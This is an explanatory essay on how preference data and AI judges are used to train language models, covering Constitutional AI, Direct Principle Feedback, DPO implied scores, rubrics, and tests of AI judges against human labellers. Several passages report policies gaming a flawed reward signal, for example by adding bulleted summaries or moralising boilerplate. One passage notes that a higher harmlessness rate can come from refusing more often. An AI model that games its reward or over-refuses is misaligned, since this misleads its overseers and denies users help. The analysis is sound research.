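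The evasive assistant suggests that human data can be more biased than the rule implies. Hiring more workers would not have helped, since they would all have followed the same instruction. Shared tastes also bias the data. If most workers like a firm moral tone, the utility function learns to reward it, and more labels from the same pool reinforce that bias.

### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI replaces human harmlessness labels with a model's judgments based on written principles, but keeps human labels for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, which they describe as ad hoc choices for research. Only the second of the method's two stages produces preferences.

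The first stage produces better answers for a model to imitate. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request meant to provoke a harmful response, then follows instructions to criticise its answer and rewrite it. In its critique of the app answer, the model wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Its rewrite included the same points and strongly advised against the hacking. The team repeated this process four times per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and trained a pretrained model on all the rewrites along with ordinary helpful answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. For large models, asking for a rewrite without a critique worked almost as well.

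The second stage starts from the first stage's model, which writes two answers to each provoking prompt. A separate feedback model, usually one trained only on web text, receives the conversation, one randomly drawn principle and the two answers, labelled A and B. One principle asks which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The developers take the probabilities the feedback model assigns to A and B and rescale them to add up to 1.

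If the feedback model gives 0.51 to the curt refusal and 0.09 to the app answer, with the remainder on other tokens, the rescaled values are 85% and 15%. (After the first stage the model should seldom write anything like the app answer, so most real pairs are closer than this one.) The data point is the prompt, both answers and the number 0.85, which serves as a soft label. With p as the soft label for the first answer and d as its score minus the other's, the loss is

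loss = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

The loss is smallest when σ(d) = p, so a label of 85% trains the model toward a utility difference of log(0.85 / 0.15), or about 1.7. With a hard label of 100%, the loss keeps falling as d grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels, probably because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated: options it rated at 85% were right about 85% of the time.

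They also had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing, which made larger models noticeably more accurate. But once the model had argued for an option, it gave that option a probability close to 100%. The team therefore restricted every label to between 40% and 60%, which limits the score difference a single pair can imply to about 0.4. A range of 20% to 80%, with a limit of about 1.4, helped less. Without a limit, the policies learned to give more extreme answers. According to Lambert, developers now commonly use a model that explains its reasoning before selecting an answer, so they face the same problem.

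Constitutional AI fitted one utility function to a final dataset of 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by a model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people. That function then scored everything the policy generated during reinforcement learning. This makes Constitutional AI an early case of the substituted loop, although people still supplied more than two-fifths of the comparisons. Lambert's 2026 prices are a dollar or more for a human label and less than a cent for a model's. At those prices, the harmlessness labels would cost at least $183,000 from people and under $2,000 from a model.

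The feedback model's particular reading of the principles biases every label. Drawing principles at random made the scores more robust because no single wording dominated, but all the readings still came from one model. Policies trained for too long became overly harsh or added boilerplate assuring users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

Such faults are easier to correct than a bad instruction to human labellers, because relabelling the pairs takes computing time rather than a new round of paid human comparisons. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, and the policies seemed to improve. Human judges found the finished policies at least as harmless as policies trained on human harmlessness labels.

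Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3-8B, an open model much smaller than Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model. Zhang collected 11,000 conversations with rewrites and trained on 10,000 of them, then had GPT-4o compare pairs of new answers. Zhang dropped the 3% of pairs for which GPT-4o gave no preference. Finally, Zhang trained the model with DPO on 5,000 labelled pairs, without a separate utility function.

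The success rate of attacks designed to draw out harmful answers fell from 71% to 42%. The average MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, mostly because the score for the second question in each conversation dropped by a full point. Some answers ended in a loop of farewells. Zhang concludes that self-improvement may emerge only in larger models, but the study tested just one size. It also compared only the original model with the final one, so it can't show which stage made the model more resistant to attacks or which made its answers worse.

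### Direct Principle Feedback

In the first stage of Constitutional AI, each rewrite is presumably better than the draft it replaced. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) treat the two as a preference pair and skip the later ranking. For the wifi request, the app answer becomes the rejected text, and its rewrite, which explains the objection to hacking, becomes the preferred one. The curt refusal would be paired with its own rewrite. Since no one compares the app answer with the curt refusal, the data contain no direct evidence about which is worse.

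The method assumes that the rewrite is better, and an example published with Constitutional AI shows how this can fail. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first rewrite condemns theft and suggests food banks. In its next critique, the model describes this answer as perfect but then rewrites it anyway, changing little beyond replacing "against the law" with "illegal". The third rewrite adds a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and the fourth rewrite omits such talk. If developers turned each step into a preference pair, they would label all of these changes as improvements.

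Castricato and colleagues tested the method on a narrow problem. Language models often mention a topic they have been told to avoid, like people trying not to think of a pink elephant. For example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities shouldn't praise Stanford.

GPT-4 generated about 2,500 pairs of a forbidden topic and an alternative. StableBeluga2-70B, an open model, wrote dialogues in which the chatbot's last reply brought up the forbidden topic, then criticised and rewrote that reply. Filters removed any dialogue where the original reply didn't mention the topic or the rewrite still did. Castricato and colleagues used the dataset of 162,000 conversations to train two OpenHermes chat models with DPO, setting β to 0.5 to keep them close to their original behaviour. They tested the models on topic pairs not used in training.

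| Model | Mentions topic, no instruction | Mentions topic when told to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

GPT-4 judged whether each reply mentioned the topic, and on a sample of 200 replies it agreed with two human annotators 98.5% and 94.5% of the time. Training roughly halved the mentions when the instruction was present and left them unchanged when it was absent. General ability changed little. The MT-Bench score rose from 5.19 to 5.28 for the smaller model and fell from 6.28 to 6.09 for the larger.

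This shows that rewrites can teach a specific behaviour, but not that they teach it better than judged pairs would. The study didn't compare the two, and the one other training method the team tried failed to converge. Producing the final dataset took about 2,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or 45 seconds per conversation, and prototyping took another 20,000 to 30,000 hours.

People can also supply rewrites. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) pairs machine translations with human corrections. Before preference training, the base model assigned the correction a higher average probability per token than the original translation in only 58% of English to German test pairs and 59% of English to Russian pairs. The corrections therefore contained much that the model had not already learned.

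### Getting a utility function from the pairs

Castricato and colleagues trained the policy directly on the pairs, without building a separate utility function to rank new continuations. Developers who want the loop from the previous section can fit a Bradley-Terry function to the pairs, as they would with human comparisons. Or they can compute a score from the DPO-trained policy, using a result from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023).

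For a given prompt, the policy should maximise the average, over its own continuations, of

r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

The previous section gave the formula for the best policy, π*, and rearranged it into r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x), but did not show why π* is best. Substituting this for r(x, y) cancels π₀ and leaves the average of

−β · log[ π(y|x) / π*(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

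The policy has no influence on Z(x). The average of log[ π / π* ] over the policy's continuations is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are the same. So π* is the best policy, and the rearranged equation recovers the utility function from it. DPO fits π to the pairs, and dropping the term that depends only on the prompt gives the implied score of the trained policy:

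r̂(x, y) = β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Dropping that term doesn't change the ranking of answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call utility functions that differ only by such a term equivalent, and show that they have the same best policy. Under mild assumptions, every set of equivalent functions includes one in the form of an implied score, the one for which Z(x) equals 1. So in principle an implied score can express any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can.

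For the wifi request, suppose training raises the log-probability of the explained refusal from −60 under the starting model to −57, and lowers that of the app answer from −20 to −21. With β at 0.5, the implied scores are 1.5 and −0.5, which predicts an 88% preference for the refusal. The trained policy is still far more likely to write the app answer, because the score only measures how much training changed each text's log-probability.

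*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu et al., 2024) reports the same pattern in practice. Policies trained on rewrites gave the rewrite a higher implied score than the original draft but a lower probability. DPO only requires the gap between the two scores to grow, so it can make the preferred text less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected text falls more.

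Developers use the implied score in the loop by freezing a copy of the trained policy and the starting model and running each new continuation through both. A separately fitted function is usually better. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that the implied score did consistently worse than such a function in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

An experiment by Razin and colleagues shows how badly implied scores can fail on paraphrased answers. The team wrote only four preferred answers, all agreeing with a statement, and four rejected ones, all disagreeing. Separate functions and implied scores both ranked these answers perfectly. When the team paraphrased the answers, separate functions still ranked every pair correctly, but implied scores ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would have got 50% right, so the implied scores had mostly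 reversed the order. Training on so few phrases is an extreme case, but a reviser with fixed habits also produces repetitive text.

### Quality or the marks of revision?

In human comparisons, either draft can win, but in Direct Principle Feedback the preferred text is always a rewrite of the rejected one. Any habit of the reviser, such as a favourite opening, extra length or a moralising tone, therefore predicts the label. A function that only detected rewriting would get every held-out pair right, so high accuracy on such pairs proves little. During the loop, the function ranks drafts that no one has revised, and a detector would reward whichever draft sounded most like the reviser. For example, it might learn from the wifi pair that "strongly advise against" marks a good answer, and then favour the answer that advises against sharing a connection with a neighbour when another user asks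 how to do it.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested how far this happens, although they trained policies on the pairs, not utility functions. They built several datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and used each to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one, GPT-4-turbo lightly rewrote the model's draft, and the rewrite counted as preferred. In another, GPT-4-turbo judged two of the model's own drafts. In a third, GPT-4-turbo wrote its own answer from scratch, which was automatically preferred to the model's. The table gives the results with plain DPO on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. They saved 18 checkpoints per run.

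| Preferred text | Best checkpoint, change in points | Average checkpoint, change in points | Change in answer length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rewrite of the draft | +0.55 | −1.68 | +966 |
| Draft chosen by a judge | +4.00 | +0.56 | +341 |
| Stronger model's own answer | −5.00 | −6.94 | +597 |

Training on pairs in which the stronger model's answer was always preferred made the policy worse, even though those answers were presumably better. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that the policy learns from any difference between the two texts, including irrelevant ones. Light rewrites by the same strong model did much less damage, so staying close to the draft helps. But the judged drafts still did better than the rewrites and lengthened answers far less.

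However, the ranking is not stable. On the August version of the benchmark, the best checkpoints for rewrites and judged drafts were about level, at +5.05 and +5.20. The team also designed a training method that explicitly raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected one. With this method, the best checkpoint on the June questions scored +7.65 with rewrites and +4.65 with judged drafts. Choosing the best of 18 checkpoints by their benchmark scores inflates all these figures, but the averages with this method also favour rewrites. Rewrites evidently contain a usable signal about quality, and how much of it the policy learns depends on the training method.

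Zhang's looping farewells are a clearer example of a model learning the features that distinguish revised text. Many of the rewrites contained repeated emojis, and Zhang traced the loops to training on them. The model learned this behavior while imitating the rewrites, before any preference training. A utility function trained to prefer the same rewrites could easily have learned to reward emojis.

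The Pink Elephant models clearly learned more than a style, because they avoided forbidden topics that were absent from training, and did so only when instructed to. But filters had checked that one response in each training pair mentioned the forbidden topic and the other didn't, and no filter can check whether a rewrite is more helpful or better in tone.

Developers can test a fitted function by having the reviser reword drafts without improving them. If the function consistently scores the reworded versions higher, it has learned the reviser's style. Developers can also test the function on unrevised drafts that people have compared. About 400 such pairs would be enough to estimate its accuracy to within five percentage points.

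### Principles and rubrics in current training

Anthropic still trains its models on a written constitution. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the version released in January 2026 relies less on rigid rules and more on reasoning from principles. Anthropic explains that Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including conversations, suitable responses and "rankings of possible responses". Rankings are preference data, so Anthropic appears to still use the second stage of the 2022 method in some form. Anthropic also describes, on its Alignment Science blog, training a model on synthetic documents, such as fictional stories and texts about who Claude is, and then on chat transcripts. That approach needs no preference pairs and therefore no utility function.

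Many developers now write a rubric, a separate set of criteria for each prompt, and have a model check every answer against it. Lambert dates the growth of this practice to late 2024 and 2025, when developers were trying to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which uses rubrics for long research questions, a judge model scores an answer from 0 to 2 on one criterion at a time, and the training code halves the score to get a reward between 0 and 1.

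A rubric for the wifi request might give five points for withholding any method, three for explaining the objection and two for suggesting a lawful alternative. The curt refusal earns five points, and so does an answer that names the app, explains why using it is wrong and suggests asking the neighbour for the password. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) criticise fixed points for giving such different answers the same score, and for reflecting how important a criterion is rather than how well it separates the current answers. They borrow a model from educational testing, where each question has a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Their method estimates an answer's quality from which criteria it passes and which it fails. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, it scored an average of 1.7 points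 higher across four datasets than a standard reinforcement learning method. It assumes that all the criteria measure the same underlying quality, which is doubtful for a rubric that mixes safety with helpfulness.

Rubrics can also go out of date during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of responses during training and adds criteria for errors or strengths that the existing rubric misses. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. Written criteria are easier to inspect than a fitted function, but freezing them carries a similar risk.

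Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first, and expects larger projects to add human data eventually. The three main sources compare as follows.

| | Human comparisons | Constitutional AI | Direct Principle Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Hired labellers following instructions | A feedback model for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | No one; the rewrite counts as better |
| One data point | Prompt, preferred answer, rejected answer | For harmlessness: prompt, two answers, a probability for each | Prompt, draft, rewrite |
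| Result for the wifi request | Curt refusal beats app answer if the question is about harm | Curt refusal beats app answer, with a label of 85% | Explained refusal beats app answer |
| Route to a utility function | Bradley-Terry fit | Bradley-Terry fit with soft labels, mixed with human helpfulness pairs | None as published; Bradley-Terry fit or DPO's implied score |
| Cost per comparison | $1 to more than $10 | Under 1 cent for a model's label | About 45 seconds of processor time in the Pink Elephant study |
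| Built-in error | Noise, the wording of instructions, shared tastes | One model's reading of the principles, repeated in every harmlessness label | The reviser's habits, and rewrites that improve nothing |

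## What it means for a learned signal to stand in for people

Whichever source the comparisons come from, developers have to decide whether the resulting signal can replace people. It may be a fitted utility function or a language model that judges directly. Researchers have used three standards for this, which are easy to confuse:

- Label agreement: the signal picks the same continuation as a person about as often as another person would.
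- Same ordering: the signal ranks trained models, or methods of training them, in the order that people would.
- Same outcome: fresh human judges find a policy trained on the signal as good as one trained on human labels.

Developers who want to drop the later human rounds need the learned signal to produce the same outcome those rounds would have, but label agreement is a more popular standard because it is so easy to measure. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for it that needs only a modest number of human labels. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to data where different people label different items, and about 100 items are often enough. It repeatedly draws small panels of human labels, replaces one person's label with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls.

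Testing the outcome takes two training runs and a human evaluation. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes a fair test for medical models. The two models should share the same base model, cases, number of labels, training method and computing budget, and differ only in who made the labels. Developers should also set a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall they would accept. Without one, a study can find "no significant difference" just because it is small.

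### Why agreement doesn't guarantee the outcome

Suppose a noisy judge gets 30% of pairs wrong at random, while a biased judge gets 10% wrong, always by favouring an answer that ends with a bulleted summary. The biased judge looks much better on label agreement.

The noisy judge still picks the better answer 70% of the time, whatever the pair. The majority of 25 independent votes from such judges would be right about 98% of the time. Fitting a utility function to thousands of pairs has a similar effect but requires extra data. Random errors at this rate leave only 40% of the signal in each label (1 − 2 × 0.3), so for close pairs developers need about six times as many labels (1/0.4²).

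For the biased judge, suppose that one in nine of the starting model's continuations ends with a bulleted summary, and that people don't care whether it does. In about 20% of random pairs, exactly one continuation has the summary. The judge always picks that one and is wrong in half of these pairs, which gives the 10% error rate. A function fitted to these labels learns to prefer a continuation with a summary to almost any continuation without one.

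Now the function ranks 16 continuations per prompt. For about 85% of prompts, at least one continuation has a summary, and the function marks one of these as preferred. Only 11% of all the continuations the model wrote have a summary. After a few rounds, the policy may end nearly every answer with a bulleted summary, even when the user asked a yes-or-no question. The 10% error rate was an average over random pairs, but ranking tends to select the continuations that the function misjudges.

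*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even with a signal that makes no errors, training can be very slow if the signal barely separates the continuations that the policy actually writes. The usual reinforcement learning algorithms push each continuation's probability up or down according to how far its score is above or below the average for that prompt. If four summaries score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the best is 0.4 above average. If they score 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47, the ranking is the same, but the best is only 0.03 above average and the push is about 13 times weaker.

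Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance:

Var[ r(x, y) ] = ½ · average of ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )²

where y and y′ are independent continuations from the current policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the average score by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound holds for people's true preferences as well as for the function's own score.

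In one experiment, researchers treated the scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true scores and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on several utility functions, all adjusted to the same scale. One function ranked every pair as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together, with a variance of 0.111. It raised the true score much more slowly than functions that made many mistakes, including one with 66% accuracy on the policy's own text and a variance of 0.630. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, a fitted function did better than ArmoRM. Inaccurate functions lose this advantage with longer training, because the true score levels off sooner and may fall.

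Across the seven signals, the gain in true score after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own text. The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because there were only seven signals and the team had deliberately built one to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

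This problem mostly disappears if developers pair the highest-scoring continuation with the lowest and train with DPO, since that procedure uses only the ranking. It matters when developers pass the scores directly to a reinforcement learning algorithm. The variance also depends on the policy, so one model may learn slowly from a function that works well for another, even if the function has high accuracy on a benchmark.

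### How often people and models agree

The rate of human agreement that a learned signal has to match differs greatly between tasks. Stiennon and colleagues reported 73% to 77% for summaries. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that, for general instructions, a crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.801 among people who labelled 1,994 items, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On an evenly balanced two-way choice, 73% agreement is a kappa of 0.46.

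At the other extreme, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) studied experts who rated AI answers about mental health. Their intraclass correlation was 0.087 on whether an answer kept proper boundaries, meaning that less than a tenth of the variation in ratings came from differences between the answers. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On a task like this, even a nearly random judge could agree with people about as often as they agree with each other, so passing that test would be very weak evidence that a learned signal can stand in for people.

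In 2023, language models reached the human rate of agreement on ordinary text. The simulated raters in AlpacaFarm agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, one point below the held-out worker, and one GPT-4 prompt reached 68%. The simulated raters cost $12 per 1,000 labels, compared with $300 for people. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) found in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that Google's PaLM 2 L matched human choices between summaries 78% of the time, while the smallest version did so 63% of the time. The 78% is not quite comparable to the human rate of 73% to 77%, because the team tested the model only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident.

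Whether a model looks like a good substitute for people also depends heavily on how the request is worded. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, asked ten models either to choose between two answers or to score each one separately. Separate scores agreed with human labels more often for every model and dataset they could measure. For harmlessness, GPT-4's scores agreed with people 79% of the time, while its direct choices agreed only 56% of the time, which is close to chance.

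*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that people agree more with each other on pairs that AI ratings separate clearly. Developers could therefore use the model for clear cases and hire more raters for doubtful ones. This would save money, but it wouldn't catch the bias of the judge described earlier, because that model always gives bulleted summaries a clear rating, so those cases wouldn't be sent to the raters.

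### Ranking methods and models

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm so that researchers could compare training methods on simulated labels, then use human labels only for the methods that did best. The simulator therefore has to rank the methods correctly. They trained versions of LLaMA 7B on simulated labels for outputs from 10,000 instructions and had simulated raters judge the results. They then repeated this with human labels and human judges for most of the methods.

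When some existing models were included, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Some of that agreement was easy to achieve, since any sensible judge would rank GPT-4 above an untuned LLaMA. Among the six systems the team had trained, the correlation was 0.94, and the rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent systems.

The researchers had to make their simulated raters worse to get these results. They first tried a single GPT-4 prompt, which agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. With human labels, optimising harder against the fitted function eventually made the policy worse. This never happened with GPT-4's labels, and sampling 1,024 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one looked much better than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO was ahead with human labels, 55% to 51%.

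The team's explanation was that GPT-4 was too consistent. A GPT-4 label differed from the majority of three others about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for a human label. A utility function could therefore learn GPT-4's preferences unusually well, leaving fewer mistakes for the policy to exploit. The decline returned when the team replaced the single prompt with 13 simulated raters, based on different models and prompts, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Flipping 17.5% was not enough, and the random flips mattered more than the variety of raters.

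So the simulator that agreed less with people showed more accurately how training methods behave. Some of its preferences were also similar to people's. People chose the longer answer 62% of the time, and the simulated raters chose it 64% of the time. People chose answers containing lists 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the simulated raters.

Newer judges don't always rank systems as well. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five language-model judges with human votes on nine systems, using 4,000 head-to-head comparisons. Two judges misordered 2 of the 36 pairs of systems, two misordered 6, and one misordered 15. Two cheap models, Haiku and Flash-Lite, agreed with people more closely than Anthropic's larger Opus and Sonnet did. A majority vote of all five was no better than the best single judges.

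In the same study, every judge's result was consistent with random mistakes at its measured rate, but with only nine systems to rank, a systematic bias could have produced the same numbers. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found a clear bias in search engine evaluation, where language-model judges ranked every search system that used a language model above reference systems that people considered better. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, the correlation between model and human rankings was typically 0.35 or less.

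### Training on the signal and asking people

A simulator can rank methods correctly and still be poor for training. Dubois and colleagues used PPO to train policies on three kinds of labels, then asked crowdworkers to compare each policy's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Flipping a quarter of the simulated raters' labels would reduce their agreement with people from 65% to about 58%.

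| Training labels | Agreement with human majority | Decline under heavy training | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | Yes | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | At least 65% | No | 50% |
| 13 simulated raters, a quarter of labels flipped | About 58% | Yes | 43% |
| None (starting model) | – | – | 44% |

The noisy simulator was the best guide for comparing methods, but the policy trained on it was no better than the starting model. Random label errors average out only with enough data, and 10,000 pairs were evidently too few. The GPT-4 prompt matched people's rate of label agreement, but the policy trained on its labels scored five points lower than the one trained on human labels.

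Those five points are only about twice the standard error, and the label source may not explain all of them. The KL penalty was ten times stronger in the human-label runs than in the simulated ones. The same small group of crowdworkers both supplied the training labels and judged the results, which may have favoured the policy trained on their own choices.

Lee and colleagues ran the best-known test of the outcome, and their results were more favourable to AI labels. Training with such labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They took existing human comparisons of Reddit summaries and assistant dialogues and had PaLM 2 L label the same pairs. They then fitted one utility function to the human labels and another to the AI labels, trained a small PaLM 2 policy on each, and asked people to rank the answers.

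| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

For harmlessness, people judged each answer separately. They rated 88% of the answers from the policy trained on AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model. A refusal counts as harmless, so a higher rate could come from a more careful policy or from one that refuses more often.

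Both trained policies wrote longer answers than the starting model, but they still beat it after a correction for length. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement after the same correction. AI labels seemed to work better when they matched human choices more closely. Of two policies trained on AI labels that differed only in this respect, the one trained on the better-matched labels was significantly better.

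This is good evidence that a model can supply the labels for a single fitting. It is less informative about whether later human rounds can be dropped, because the human labels in this trial also came from one fixed dataset, and people didn't judge new text from either policy during training. The trial also tested direct scoring, in which a language model scores each new answer during training, without a fitted function. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those from a policy trained on a function fitted to the same model's labels. Direct scoring avoids both fitting errors and a function that goes out of date, so the result can't show which of the two mattered more.

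Later work showed that a large gain over the starting model may reflect how poor that model was. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that popular recipes first trained a model to imitate GPT-3.5, then improved it with feedback from the stronger GPT-4. When they trained the model to imitate GPT-4 from the start, it matched or beat the version trained on feedback, for every base model they tried. The feedback had largely been making up for weak examples. They didn't test a policy trained on human labels, so their result doesn't overturn the tie that Lee and colleagues found.

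Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested whether the less demanding standards predict the outcome of training. They used each of nine respected utility functions to rank 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of the model on each function's rankings, and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. The final scores are based on 12,190 votes.

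The best copy scored 1216, against 1178 for the untouched model, so it would win about 55% of comparisons between the two. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the untouched model, including the one trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest function in the test. A developer who chose a function by size or reputation could easily have gained nothing.

Accuracy on individual human preferences predicted these scores best, with a correlation of about 0.77, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. How well a function ranked 20 existing models barely predicted them. Training depends on picking the best of 16 answers from one model, but a function can rank finished models correctly by being right on average over thousands of answers.

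This seems to contradict Razin and colleagues, who found accuracy a poor predictor. The training method probably explains much of the difference, since DPO on ranked pairs ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Frick and colleagues also found that a function's performance on its weaker categories of prompt predicted the outcome better than its average performance did, as one would expect if the policy exploits whichever weakness it finds.

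None of the nine policies had a counterpart trained on fresh human labels, so even this experiment can't measure what is lost by replacing people. There is even less evidence in medicine. Several teams have trained clinical models on AI judges' scores, but *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* found no prospective study among them that isolated the effect of using AI labels instead of clinicians' labels and measured it independently of the judge.

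### Votes and stated preferences

All three standards assume there is one human judgement to match. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, show how much the way people express that judgement matters. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes. Comparing answers to the same question reduces the effect of a topic's popularity, although early or prominent answers still get more votes.

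Four language models then tried to rank the answers. Their average rank correlation with the votes ranged from −0.13 to 0.18, where guessing would give 0. The models also wrote their own answers for each level of popularity, adding claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning to make an answer more popular. On the real sites, popular answers stood out more for emotion and memorable phrasing. A popularity predictor fitted to the models' answers reached a correlation of 0.95 on those answers, but its correlation with real votes was −0.07.

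Despite this apparent failure to match people, when the team showed 100 annotators an AI answer next to a real one, they preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of comparisons, even though they nearly always thought the real answer was more likely to be human. A signal fitted to side-by-side choices could therefore predict those choices accurately and still be useless for predicting votes. Votes aren't necessarily the better target, since a moving or funny answer can be wrong. Developers have to decide what they want the signal to predict, and they can't settle that by measuring label agreement.

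### When the "human" is another reward model

Most experiments on replacing repeated human comparisons use a gold reward model instead of people. Gao, Wolf, Xiong and their colleagues did this, as did Razin and colleagues, who used ArmoRM. Because the same model supplies the labels and judges the resulting policy, a good result shows that one learned scorer can imitate another. This applies to the encouraging result of Xiong and colleagues, where UltraRM-13B supplied both the fresh labels and the final scores.

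People contradict themselves, so their preferences are probably harder to learn than those of a gold model, which a similar neural network may learn easily. The two networks may also share blind spots, such as a bias towards longer answers, that neither training nor evaluation would reveal. AlpacaFarm shows that this danger is real. Results from its single GPT-4 prompt suggested that developers could keep optimising well past the point where human judges saw the policy getting worse.

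Using a language model only as the final judge causes a milder version of the problem. Sharma and colleagues deliberately used the same model and prompt to give feedback and to evaluate the results, so that AI feedback would have its best chance, and imitation still did about as well. But GPT-4 may also favour text that imitates GPT-4, so human judges might have ranked the two methods differently.

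Experiments with a gold model are still useful for finding failures. If a fitted function can't match the judgments of a perfectly consistent judge that outputs a single number, it will probably have trouble matching people's judgments too. These experiments can also isolate causes. Razin and colleagues could build a function with perfect accuracy and low variance only because they had the exact "true" scores, which nobody has for people. A gold model also lets researchers cheaply compare many designs, such as different numbers of labels or different ways of pairing answers.

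A gold model can't show how large the loss would be with real people, or how many rounds a developer could safely skip. To estimate either, researchers need at least a few runs with human labels and human judges, as in AlpacaFarm. The human labels for its 10,000 instructions cost $3,000, and each human evaluation of a model cost $242.

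## Whether human judgement can be written as a single score

A gold reward model ranks continuations in one fixed order, so a fitted utility function always has an order to recover. Fitting one to human comparisons assumes that people's preferences also follow a single order. But a person might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, one scale might not fit raters who disagree, and a rater might not give the same answer twice.

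### Preferences that run in circles

Suppose three raters rank three answers to the same prompt. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single score can match all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Each answer wins half of its comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same utility and predicts an even split on pairs that split two to one.

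This is a Condorcet cycle, a term from social choice theory, which studies how groups combine individual preferences. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a score can agree with the majority on every pair if and only if there is no such cycle. They find that with three answers, about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings produce one. The chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of answers grows.

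This is less damaging than it sounds. The proof assumes that raters draw their rankings independently at random and limits how much better one answer can be than another, whereas nearly all real raters would put a sensible answer above gibberish. The loop also needs only the best and worst of 8 or 16 continuations, so a cycle among the mediocre ones does little harm. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them all, so a score can still put the fourth on top. Under the same random model, though, such winners also become rare as the number of answers grows.

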